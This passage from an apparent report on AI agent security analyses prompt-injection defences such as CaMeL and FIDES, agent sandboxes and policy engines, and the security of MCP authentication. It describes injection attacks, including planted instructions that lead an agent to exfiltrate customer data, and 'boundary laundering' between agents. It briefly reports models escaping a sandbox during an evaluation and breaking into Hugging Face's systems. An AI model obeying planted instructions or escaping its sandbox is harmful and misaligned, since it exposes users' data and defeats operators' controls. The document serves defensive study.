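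Plan-then-execute makes the email assistant only slightly less useful, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. But owners also want to make requests like "reply with the information the sender is asking for". The assistant then has to use the stranger's email to decide what to look up, and an injection could make it look up more than it should and hide the result in the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking the owner to confirm each message, but even an attentive owner might miss hidden text. Choosing a pattern therefore involves deciding which requests the assistant will no longer accept.

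### What publication produced

The two years between Willison's blog post and CaMeL are a good example of how publishing a design lets others find and fix its flaws. Willison had described the dual-model pattern without building it. Google DeepMind's researchers found that an attacker could change the address, which Willison says he hadn't known, and designed a remedy. They didn't need access to a working product to find the flaw or design the remedy.

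Others soon built related systems. At Microsoft, Salem, Tople and colleagues (2025) helped design FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential, and enforces fixed policies on it. By June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) listed five such systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, and described recent research as converging on defences outside the model. *CaMeLoT* adds formal checks of a plan before it runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate a computer, but replaces the data policies with restrictions on how the program may call the quarantined model.

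*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that gives the planning model slightly more information. When the agent retrieves an invoice, the model gets a reference number and a short summary with details such as the vendor, amount and due date. If the agent then proposes to send the invoice, a policy engine approves that exact request, and a separate program checks the approval before sending the file. Changing the recipient cancels the approval. With the small model GPT-4o mini, the system reduced successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 31.5% to 0.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70% to 61%.

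Outsiders also found faults in CaMeL. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports two gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels. One occurs when a program skips a branch, which can reveal something about a private value just as taking the branch can. The other is in the ordinary code that surrounds the interpreter and reruns failed programs without tracking what a failure might reveal. These gaps matter because CaMeL's main advantage over a filter is the strength of its guarantee, although each gap concerns small amounts of information and many systems of this kind tolerate one leaked bit per run.

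Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more serious problem in teams of agents. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL without data policies, and asked the coordinating agent to send a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A second agent retrieved the applicants from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents followed their plans correctly, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

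The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They prove that in any such hierarchy of agents with at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will break the guarantee, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass results along. Their solution sends instructions and data separately and makes the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output.

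On the 949 cases of the paper's multi-agent AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new version. Every attack in the 0.2% used boundary laundering. The attacks were fixed, so the 0.2% measures how often existing attacks happened to exploit this gap, and an attacker who had read the paper could target it deliberately. On AssetOpsBench, the new version lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

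That is a real drawback of publishing the flaw. But the same paper includes the fix, and it came out when few companies had systems that needed it. Architectures benefit more from this kind of scrutiny than filters do, because adding a rule to an architecture can block an entire route of attack.

### Whether products have adopted the patterns

McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, wrote in *Inside the lethal trifecta* (2026) that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern, and that nobody had built a version of CaMeL fit for production. The harnesses he named were Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI.

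Microsoft provides the clearest evidence that the gap is narrowing. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that the company had released FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Labels follow each piece of content through the tool calls, and the framework checks its policies before a sensitive tool runs. Microsoft credits the published FIDES paper for the design, which developers no longer have to implement themselves. The release protects only the agents whose developers use the feature.

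Google's Chrome has adopted less of the idea. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model that checks each action the browser's agent proposes and vetoes any that don't serve the user's goal. This checker receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. Parker says the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the checker. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, still credited CaMeL in August 2026.

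However, Chrome's planning model reads web pages, which the dual-model pattern forbids. An injection can influence the plan, but it still has to get an action past the checker. The checker is also a model making a judgement, so it doesn't provide CaMeL's guarantee. Chrome adds firmer limits, including a restriction on which websites the agent may use during a task, though a model helps decide which sites are relevant.

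McKerchar's claim is therefore too broad if it covers every agent product, because Microsoft has released a system closely related to CaMeL in a widely available toolkit. But neither that release nor Chrome's checker fully implements CaMeL, and neither contradicts what he wrote about the five harnesses he named.

### Why a tested idea can go unused

Most of the harnesses on McKerchar's list are for programming, a task these patterns suit badly. An agent that fixes a bug has to run the program, read the error and decide what to try next. It can't plan every step in advance, and the error may contain text from a stranger. Of the six patterns, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply only the dual-model one to their software engineering agent. They also doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. A company that sells an agent on its ability to do almost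 anything won't want to limit it.

The costs are also easier to see than the benefits. Suppose an ordinary task costs 10 cents in tokens, and each failed task costs a dollar because a person has to do it instead. If the agent completes 84% of tasks without CaMeL and 77% with it, CaMeL adds about 7 cents per task in failures and 18 cents in tokens, or 25 cents in total. If an injection would otherwise succeed in one task out of 100,000, CaMeL pays for itself only if the average successful attack costs more than $25,000. An agent that can make large payments might meet that condition, but one that sorts newsletters won't. The dollar, the 10 cents and the attack rate are invented, but the example shows that a company could understand CaMeL well and still reasonably decide against it.

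A company also can't easily tell how often attacks would succeed. McKerchar describes the threat as still mostly theoretical, meaning that the best-known examples are research demonstrations. He also cites a Google study of public web pages, which found that malicious injection attempts rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without a well-known disaster, product teams will hear far more complaints about failed tasks than about injections. Benchmark results don't help them much either, because a filter that is cheaper and completes more tasks can also have an attack success rate of zero.

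Someone also has to document each tool's output, decide which sources to trust and write the policies, which the published code can't do for them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider CaMeL's custom interpreter a heavy burden in itself. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes making checks stricter or looser depending on the risk of the action, which would reduce interruptions, but a company would still have to classify its actions by risk. Toolkits like Microsoft's can remove the programming work, but not the need to decide, for example, whether to trust a supplier's invoices.

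Swire's third assumption, that good defences spread once published, fails here. In the earlier calculation, low adoption could make publishing harmful, but that is unlikely for CaMeL because the design gives attackers almost nothing to use against agents that don't have it. Low adoption mostly delays the benefit. In the three years between Willison's post and Microsoft's release, many agents went into use with little more than a filter. McKerchar advises companies not to wait for the architectures and to start with controls such as sandboxes, which most harnesses already include but many leave switched off.

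## Open-source sandboxes and policy engines

A sandbox takes developers less work to adopt than CaMeL, because they can put it around an existing agent. Companies open-sourced many sandboxes and policy engines in 2026, so attackers can read the code that confines the agents they want to hijack. Publishing this code is less worrying than publishing a filter, because maintainers can usually patch security holes in a sandbox. The benefit of openness depends on whether anyone looks for those holes and whether users get the fixes.

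### One action through Strands Box

Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Strands Box as a developer preview in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* reports that it runs on Macs with Apple chips and that a Linux version is planned. *Strands Box, software abierto que aísla agentes de IA* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that its licence is Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and resell the code.

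Strands Box confines an agent with Seatbelt, a macOS feature that makes the kernel (the core of the operating system) block access beyond set limits. The agent's shell commands, Python code, calls to outside tools and network traffic each go through a checkpoint. Marc Brooker, the AWS engineer who wrote the company's post on the design, says the sandbox guarantees that "the policy layer is the only way out of the box."

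Suppose a company's agent is investigating a customer's complaint and runs a shell command to read a file in the customer-data directory. The shell checkpoint queries the policy engine, which refuses anything that no rule permits. A rule permits this command, so the checkpoint runs it and records it in a history that all four checkpoints share. A prompt injection in the complaint then leads the agent to run a Python script that tries to send the customer's details to an outside website. The script can't reach the network directly, so its request goes to the network checkpoint, called the gateway, which queries the same engine. One of the company's rules forbids outbound web requests after the agent has read customer data. The engine finds the earlier command in the history, so the gateway refuses the request.

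An ordinary sandbox might have let this through, since the agent was allowed to read the file and perhaps to contact the website. Chu raised this problem of an agent doing harm by combining individually authorised steps.

Strands Box's rule is less precise than CaMeL's labels because the history records what the agent did but not which later values came from a file it read. After reading customer data, the agent can't even ask a courier's website about a delivery. But the agent doesn't have to plan its work in advance, so Strands Box suits programming agents, for which CaMeL works poorly.

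A company can also switch off this protection by accident. If its configuration file lists the customer-data directory as one the agent may use directly, the operating system lets the agent read those files without consulting the policy engine or recording the read in the history. The engine then finds no earlier read and doesn't apply the rule. The company has to keep the directory off that list so that the agent can reach it only through the checkpoints.

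### Rules about what happened earlier

The rules are written in Dogwood, a language that AWS released in August 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Dogwood builds on Cedar, an earlier AWS language that evaluates each request separately. A Dogwood rule can also depend on whether something happened within a certain period, how many times it happened, or the total of a series of amounts. Brooker's examples include letting an agent publish code only after its tests pass, and limiting payments to $100 a day. In another AWS example, an agent may post to Slack three times in ten minutes. If it tries to post a fourth time, the refusal names the rule so that the agent can wait. A hijacked agent would also see the rule, but couldn't use it to post more often.

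Small differences in how a rule is written can determine whether it works. AWS gives the example of a $5,000 limit and an agent that requests three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so the engine allows all three and $6,000 leaves the account. If it adds up requests, the third brings the total to $6,000 and the engine refuses it. Keeping the first version secret wouldn't make it safe, because an agent could exceed the limit without an attacker. Publishing the mistake helps others who write such rules.

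Cedar comes with tools that analyse a set of rules mathematically, but they don't work on the rules about earlier events that Dogwood allows. Brooker also admits that Dogwood rules can look hard to read and write. He says the best coding agents already write them well, and AWS supplies instructions for agents to follow. If a company uses an agent to write the rules, a model is drafting the rules that will confine a model, so someone still needs to be able to read them.

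### Keys the agent never holds

An agent often needs a secret key to use an outside service, and an injection can make it reveal any key it holds. Strands Box gives the agent a placeholder instead, a token that is useless elsewhere. The agent includes the placeholder in its request, and the gateway replaces it with the real key as the request leaves. If an injection makes the agent print all its settings, the attacker gets only the placeholder.

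Placeholder keys satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle unusually well. Everyone can read how the gateway exchanges a placeholder for the real key, which stays outside the sandbox and can be replaced by its owner if it leaks. But placeholders protect keys only from theft. A hijacked agent can still ask the gateway to make a payment with the real key, so the company also needs a rule about payments.

Several other products use the same idea. wal.sh's *Agent Sandbox Architectures* describes a version in Deno Sandbox, where the real key appears only when the sandbox contacts a host that the developer has approved. Docker Sandboxes also has a proxy that hides credentials from the agent, according to INNOQ (2026). A vendor could hardly keep this design secret, because anyone who runs an agent in the sandbox can see the placeholder. Publishing the code also lets others check that the real key doesn't reach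 the agent another way.

### More code to trust

Brooker acknowledges that the main weakness of Strands Box is that users have to trust all of its interpreters and its network checkpoint, which are complex programs. Help Net Security quotes him as saying that "more code means more opportunity for bugs", and that a bug could let an agent bypass the rules. AWS wrote this code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it partly by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail.

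A system's trusted computing base is the code its security depends on. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* traces the preference for keeping it small to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, which recommended simple mechanisms and open design. Strands Box follows the recommendation of open design but falls short on simplicity. The same post quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, who argues that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, unnecessary code becomes that much more of a liability.

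Suppose, for illustration, that one line in 10,000 contains a bug that lets an agent get around the rules. A sandbox with 5,000 lines would have half a bug on average, and one with 50,000 lines would have five. Outside reviewers would have to find nine out of ten bugs in the larger program to make the two equal. This suggests that publishing a large program makes up for its size only if people review it thoroughly. However, the smaller program might not be able to enforce a rule about customer data at all.

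### Three other projects

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April 2026, is a set of seven packages, including a policy engine that checks each action before it runs. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* reports that the toolkit connects to the hooks that popular agent frameworks provide for outside code. Developers can therefore add it without rewriting their agents. However, once the engine has allowed a program to start, the program may act without going back through the framework, so the agent may need a sandbox as well. The toolkit also includes a classifier that judges what an agent intends, which has the same weaknesses as any other filter.

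Nono relies on the kernel to enforce its limits, using Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux, according to Help Net Security's *Nono*. A process can't remove these limits once they are in place. During each tool call, Nono can also give the tool its own placeholder key and access to only the files and sites it needs. Luke Hinds, who co-founded the company behind Nono, previously built Sigstore, a widely used system for verifying where software comes from.

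OpenSandbox addresses a different problem, that every sandbox has its own commands. Agentic AI Foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) describes a common set of commands for creating a sandbox, working inside it and deleting it. The isolation comes from Docker or Kubernetes, two established systems for running software in containers. A developer can switch between them without rewriting the agent, but the agent is only as well confined as the chosen system allows.

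| Project | What it enforces | Licence | Maintainer | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Box | Limits set by the operating system, and rules about sequences of actions | Apache 2.0 | AWS | In preview since October 2026 |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Rules on actions that pass through an agent framework | Open source | Microsoft, which plans to hand it to a foundation | Dify's marketplace and the Haystack project carry integrations |
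| Nono | Kernel limits on files, network and tools | Open source | nolabs | Over 3,100 GitHub stars, more than 80 contributors, and a named user at Datadog |
| OpenSandbox | The isolation that Docker or Kubernetes provides | Apache 2.0 | A project of the Agentic AI Foundation | The foundation announced it in October 2026 |

Nono has the best evidence of use in the table. An independent developer also chose it for his own computer and wrote a guide to it, *You better put your Agent in a Sandbox* (Merikan, 2026). GitHub stars are weak evidence of security, though. TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* reports that OpenClaw, the assistant whose main session ran outside any sandbox by default, gathered more than 20,000 stars in its first three months. The analyst Torsten Volk told TechTarget that one person had written OpenClaw as a proof of concept and never intended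 it for production use.

### What outsiders can reuse and test

Open code lets developers build on each other's work. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototype sandboxes that can run commands for the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. One prototype uses Microsoft's open-source Quicksand, so Willison's team didn't have to write that part. All three prototypes accept the same commands, so a user can replace one with another.

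Outsiders can also test a sandbox without asking the vendor. The German consultancy TNG Technology Consulting gave agents a fake app containing secret keys and tried six types of attack on four sandboxes, including Nono and the one built into Claude Code. *AI Insight #5* reports that none blocked everything, but all four were better than no sandbox. TNG built two of the four, which is a reason to be cautious about any ranking, but the general result is more believable because TNG admitted that its own sandboxes also let some attacks through.

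Such tests don't require the source code, because a tester only has to run the attacks and see which succeed. The source is more useful for explaining a failure. With it, a tester can find the line responsible, check whether other products that reuse the code have the same problem, and suggest a fix.

Builders can also publish what they know a sandbox won't stop. *Inside the Codex sandbox* does this for OpenAI's coding agent. By default, commands can change files in the project folder and read most of the disk, but can't use the network. OpenAI lets commands read so much because programming tools need files from all over the computer, and warns that commands may therefore be able to read secret keys. It also explains that an agent could alter a tool in the project folder that the user's editor later runs outside the sandbox. Hall and colleagues wanted builders to publish threat models like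 this one. A company that reads it knows to move its keys elsewhere and check the project's tools for changes.

### Whether open projects fix flaws faster

Sandboxes for coding agents have serious flaws. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* cites one from 2026 that let agents escape on more than one operating system. It also warns that containers share the host computer's kernel, so a kernel flaw can break their isolation. A microVM, a small virtual machine that starts in a fraction of a second, has its own kernel.

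To find out whether open projects repair such flaws faster, researchers would need to know when each flaw entered the code, when someone first reported it, and when users received the fix. A public repository usually shows the first and last dates, while a closed product may show only the last. After the Claude Code leak, even the fix date for the deny-rule flaw was unclear. Counting advisories wouldn't settle the question, since well-studied products have more of them.

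Homebrew, a program that installs software on Macs and Linux computers, shows how much an open project's history can reveal. Like an AI agent, it has to run code that its users haven't read. In *Package Manager Sandboxing*, Nesbitt (2026), who helps maintain Homebrew, links to the public record of each change to its sandboxing. In June 2026 Homebrew added a Linux sandbox that used a tool called Bubblewrap. By July the maintainers had replaced it with Landlock, and by August they had removed Bubblewrap from the project. Version 7.0.0, released on 13 September with a public advisory, closed a way out of the macOS sandbox. Changes to the sandbox's rules now need a security review.

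Anybody can therefore check that the maintainers fixed the flaw and how they did it, though this doesn't show that they were faster than a company with closed code would have been. Fixing a flaw in public can also alert attackers to it. Four days before the release, a developer proposed extending the sandbox to the unpacking of archives, so anyone following the project could infer that this step wasn't yet confined. Attackers can use the time between a public fix and its installation, so automatic updates matter even more for an open sandbox than for a closed one.

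On present evidence, openness makes repairs easier to verify, but the claim that it also makes them faster is unproven.

### Unread code, duplicate tools and misleading labels

A public repository doesn't guarantee that anyone competent has read it. Microsoft's toolkit comes with more than 9,500 tests, which is useful, but Microsoft wrote both the tests and the code. Dogwood's source is also public, but InfoQ reported in August that AWS wasn't accepting outside contributions until the language was more stable. Outsiders could report a problem, but they had to either wait for AWS to fix it or maintain a modified copy themselves.

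Review is also harder when there are so many similar projects. The security engineer akingscote (2026) calls the field "exhaustive and exhausting" in *Sandboxing and AI*, a survey that takes over an hour to read and still leaves tools out. Amiet's *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares Nono with three other products that do overlapping jobs. AWS alone has released several tools. Its *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a system that runs scripts under Cedar rules, and Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model* describes a shell that starts with no files, network or keys. These tools differ in purpose, but a researcher with a free week can examine only one or two of them, so each new project can leave fewer volunteers to review the others.

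Some of these projects will probably lose their maintainers. An abandoned sandbox is dangerous because it still seems to work, so its users notice nothing until someone exploits an unfixed flaw. AWS says openly that it offers no support for Pizza Bot, a free program for agents that work in the background, and that users are responsible for keeping it up to date. An open licence lets a willing developer take over an abandoned project, which would be impossible with closed code.

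Users may also trust the word "sandbox" too much. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software company, argues that many sandboxes are badly built and that buyers have lacked a way to tell. He recommends a public scoring scheme from March 2026 that rates seven layers of protection separately, including files, network and credentials. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means nothing enforces the protection, and 1 means the agent can ignore it. A score of 2 means the agent can't get around the software but an operator could reconfigure it, 3 means the kernel enforces the protection irreversibly, and 4 means the protection is part of the system's structure.

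On that scale, Nono's Landlock limits would score 3. Strands Box's rules would probably score 2, even though they can express things that Nono's kernel limits can't, so a higher score doesn't always mean a more useful product. The scheme would still be better than a single word, particularly if outsiders could check each score against the code.

Homebrew's maintainers caution in their release notes that the tool's sandbox mainly limits accidental damage and "cannot make untrusted software safe to run".

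### Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of digital products, legally requires some of this maintenance. Manufacturers have the heaviest duties. They must handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period and send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting one. The act places no duties on volunteers who contribute code to someone else's open-source project or on developers who publish a program without making money from it.

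The act sets lighter rules for open-source stewards. These are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but aren't its manufacturer. A steward must have a documented security policy that covers how it handles vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in development. The authorities can't fine stewards for breaking these rules.

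Under the act as adopted, manufacturers' reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. Most other provisions, including the article on stewards, apply from 11 December 2027.

The legal duties for a sandbox therefore depend on who runs the project and how they earn money. A foundation that looks after OpenSandbox or takes over Microsoft's toolkit could well be a steward. A company that sells a product based on its own sandbox is more likely to be a manufacturer. The act may help volunteers most through its rules for companies that use their code, some of which might otherwise copy it without reading it. A manufacturer that builds an open-source sandbox into its product must check the component with due care, report any vulnerability it finds to the maintainers, and share any fix it has written.

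### What companies gain from openness

Most of the people who argue for open agent defences here have a commercial interest in them. AWS's documentation states that AgentCore, its commercial service for running agents, uses the Dogwood language for rules about earlier events. Every company that learns Dogwood becomes more likely to buy the service. In August, AWS said that the interpreter it had published was for testing the language, not for production. A company that wanted to enforce Dogwood rules on real agents therefore had to pay for AgentCore or build much of the system itself, including a reliable and secure record of events. AWS later released the local engine that Strands Box uses, which gives such companies another option.

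In an announcement that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted as *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, AWS says it published Dogwood so that customers can see how the system evaluates their rules. Customers benefit from this whatever AWS's motives are. They can run the three-transfer example and see whether the engine refuses the third transfer. They can't learn from the code whether AWS will still maintain Dogwood in five years, but the company's commercial interest may be reassuring there, since it has a paid service that depends on the same language.

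## The Model Context Protocol as an open standard

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had to be published because a standard must be public to be useful, whereas AWS could have kept Dogwood's source private and still sold the service that uses it. It is still unclear whether publishing a standard also spreads good security practice. MCP's maintainers have added security rules in every revision since the original, and researchers have scanned thousands of servers to find out how many operators follow them.

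### One tool call from request to result

Suppose the email assistant searches a mailbox that another company runs. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles in such a connection. The host is the application the owner uses, the client is the part of that application that manages the connection, and the server is the program that offers the tools.

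The client requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the format of its inputs. The harness passes this list to the model. When the owner asks for a summary of her accountant's emails, the model chooses the search tool and fills in the accountant's address. The client sends the call as a structured message, with an access token that identifies the mailbox the client may search. The server checks the token, runs the search and returns the emails for the model to summarise.

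Since July 2026, a server that needs the owner's answer partway through a call can reply that it needs more input. The client then asks the owner and repeats the original request with the answer attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this to have the owner confirm the cost of a new project, or confirm a query that would delete data, according to the release post, Model Context Protocol (2026).

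The standard covers the format of the exchange and not the model's judgement. A server can check that a token is valid, but not whether the owner wanted a search or a planted email prompted it. Tool descriptions, which the server's developer writes, can also carry prompt injections. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found poisoned tools in 5.5% of 1,899 servers.

Many servers run on the owner's computer. The host starts such a server as an ordinary program and exchanges messages with it through its standard input and output (stdio).

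### From Anthropic to a foundation

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it a year later to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation announced on 9 December 2025. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes the new foundation as a directed fund under the Linux Foundation. Its first projects were MCP, an agent framework from the payments company Block, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, and it now also hosts OpenSandbox. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as its platinum members. MCP's maintainers still make the project's decisions under its existing governance model, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol*, and the foundation doesn't write the specification.

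Neutral ownership presumably makes it easier for companies to build on a rival's invention. By the time of the donation, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Cursor supported MCP, and developers had created over 10,000 servers, according to SD Times' *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation*. In July 2026 the maintainers counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software development kits (SDKs), the official libraries for building clients and servers. Automated systems download the same library repeatedly, so the number of users is far smaller.

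### Five revisions

The maintainers name each revision by its date. The first, dated 5 November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to MCP's origins as a tool for local connections. Someone logged in to a laptop doesn't need to log in again to use a program it starts. But if a developer puts the same program at a public web address, anyone can send it requests.

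The March 2025 revision added an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1, as the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog records. Under OAuth, a person logs in at an authorisation server, and the application receives a token with limited powers instead of the password. Clients must also use PKCE, a safeguard in which the client creates a one-time secret, sends a scrambled version of it with the login request, and reveals the original when it collects the token. A thief who intercepts the login code can't exchange it for a token without that secret. The same revision let servers label their tools as read-only or destructive, though a malicious server can label its tools falsely.

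The June 2025 revision tied each token to one server. Suppose the assistant connects to the mail server and to a criminal's weather server. If the weather server obtained a token that worked on the mail server, the criminal could read the owner's mail. To prevent this, clients must name the intended server when they request a token, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog. Servers have to check that the token was meant for them, so a token for the weather server cannot be used to read mail.

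The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for the November 2025 revision lists a way for clients to ask for consent to further permissions as they need them. An assistant could start with permission to read mail and request permission to send it later. The revision also changed how an unfamiliar client identifies itself to an authorisation server. Many clients had used dynamic client registration, in which the client registers automatically and supplies the web address that should receive its login codes. The maintainers now preferred a document that the client's developer publishes at a fixed web address.

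The July 2026 revision mostly makes MCP easier to run at scale, but it also closes some gaps in the login process. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to keep each authorisation server's credentials separate and formally deprecates dynamic client registration. Each web request must now include the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can block a tool without reading the whole message.

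The changelogs distinguish between what developers must do and what they should do, and whether a protection works can depend on that difference. The table gives the main examples.

| Revision | Required | Recommended or offered |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authentication for remote servers | |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for servers that use the authorisation framework, and PKCE in clients | Dynamic client registration, labels on tools |
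| June 2025 | Tokens tied to one server | Questions to the user during a call |
| November 2025 | | Published client documents, permissions in stages |
| July 2026 | Separate credentials for each authorisation server, and a check on who issued a login code | Authorisation servers naming themselves in their replies |

The last row shows how a requirement can depend on a recommendation. An attacker may try to make a client that uses several authorisation servers send one server's login code to another. To prevent this, the client must compare the issuer's name in the reply with the one it expected. But the specification only recommends that authorisation servers include their name, so the client may have nothing to compare.

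Confirmations during a call have a similar gap. The server gives the client text that records the state of the request, and the client returns it with the user's answer. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) explains that the server must protect this text from tampering if it affects authorisation or business logic, and must not accept it twice if the action should happen only once. Setting an expiry date and tying the text to a particular user and request are only recommended, so a server could meet every requirement and still accept an approval that is months old.

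The largest gap is that the protocol doesn't require operators to use its authorisation framework. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), a vendor's blog post, points out that the framework's rules are demanding but apply only to operators who choose to implement it. A server's list of tools also doesn't show whether the server checks who is calling.

### How many servers check who is calling

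Zhou and colleagues ran the most useful test of whether these rules have spread. They searched two internet-scanning services, FOFA and Shodan, for signs of MCP, sent an MCP greeting to each of the 28,715 candidate addresses they found, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one false positive. Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29.00% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

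A server without authentication isn't necessarily dangerous, since a public weather service may not need any. The researchers examined a random selection of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database, including names, addresses and telephone numbers.

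Bloomberry (2026) tracked servers that companies run for outside customers and found 1,412 by February 2026, of which 38.7% required no authentication. That share is nearly the same as for the internet as a whole, which includes servers run by hobbyists.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a much worse result. Padilla, an independent researcher, gathered addresses from eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them with a tool he had built. He found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in Zhou and colleagues' sample. Some of the servers without OAuth may have used fixed keys, as nearly a third of Zhou and colleagues' servers did, so fewer than 91.8% may have been open to everyone. Padilla's tests also work best on servers that let strangers in, so his sample may overrepresent open ones.

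Scans can also measure which revision a server uses. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026 and reported that 89.4% used the March 2025 revision, while under 2% used either of the two that followed. These figures may understate support for the newer revisions. A client opens by proposing a version, and the server normally agrees if it supports it. Censys wrongly believed that the March 2025 revision was the latest, so its scanner may have proposed that one, and many up-to-date servers would then have agreed to it. The 8.3% that answered with the original revision probably couldn't use anything newer, even though its replacement had been out for 13 months.

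| Study | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberry | 1,412 company-run servers, to February 2026 | 38.7% without authentication |
| Censys | 12,520 reachable services, April 2026 | 8.3% reported the original revision |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 remote servers, published May 2026 | 40.55% without authentication, 30.45% with OAuth |
| Padilla | 414 tested servers, July 2026 | 91.8% without OAuth |

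Nobody has followed the same servers from one revision to the next, so the figures don't show whether practice is improving. The population also changes quickly, and 41.6% of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one run had disappeared three days later. He takes this as a sign of hasty deployment, though short-lived demonstrations would produce the same result. All four studies collected most or all of their data before the July 2026 revision came out.

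Archestra's *State of MCP, mid-2026 snapshot* (2026), from another vendor, takes a more favourable view. It says that every server once had its own login scheme, but that remote servers have now mostly converged on OAuth 2.1 with PKCE. Zhou and colleagues' data only partly support this, with 51% of the servers that required authentication using OAuth. That is still 2,428 servers whose users can log in through a common process, which would have been very unlikely without a published standard.

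### Common flaws among servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth for nine kinds of flaw. They found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The sample isn't representative, because they tested only servers with dynamic client registration, and connection failures and company access controls ruled out many of those. Servers that restrict registration more tightly might have fewer flaws.

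The most common flaw, found in 114 of the 119 servers, was letting anyone register a client and accepting whatever web address it gave for receiving login codes. An attacker could register their own address, persuade someone to approve what looked like a normal login, and receive the code. Many servers had more than one flaw. Of the 119, 81 accepted logins without PKCE or with a weakened form of it, and 72 had consent pages that did not show the user where the login code would go.

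All three flaws concern checks that the specification, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, only recommended to authorisation servers. The March 2025 revision required clients to use PKCE, for example, but an attacker can send a request without it, so the protection depends on the server refusing such requests. Zhou and colleagues want the maintainers to require servers to refuse them and to limit registration addresses.

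Flaws in older parts of OAuth were much rarer. Only six servers let someone use a login code twice, and three had a missing or predictable value in the field that protects against forged requests. One likely reason is that existing OAuth libraries handle these checks automatically.

Ordinary OAuth providers have this problem too. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 such providers, 97 of which left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attackers could get around PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers, but the two samples are too different to attribute the gap to the MCP standard.

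The evidence so far only partly supports the claim that an open standard spreads security improvements. The Model Context Protocol spread a common way to log in, but many operators didn't turn it on, and those who did often left out checks that the specification recommended but did not require.

A common format also helps attackers find servers whose operators did nothing to secure them. Censys used a single kind of scan to list each server's tools without running them. It found roughly 90 servers with tools named "run_command", "shell_exec" or something similar. Some were probably decoys, like one server that offered what looked like a company's production keys. An attacker can run the same scan, whereas with private interfaces they would have to study each product separately. A login requirement can solve this problem, but secrecy can't, because the scanner sends the same request as a legitimate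 client.

### OX Security and Anthropic

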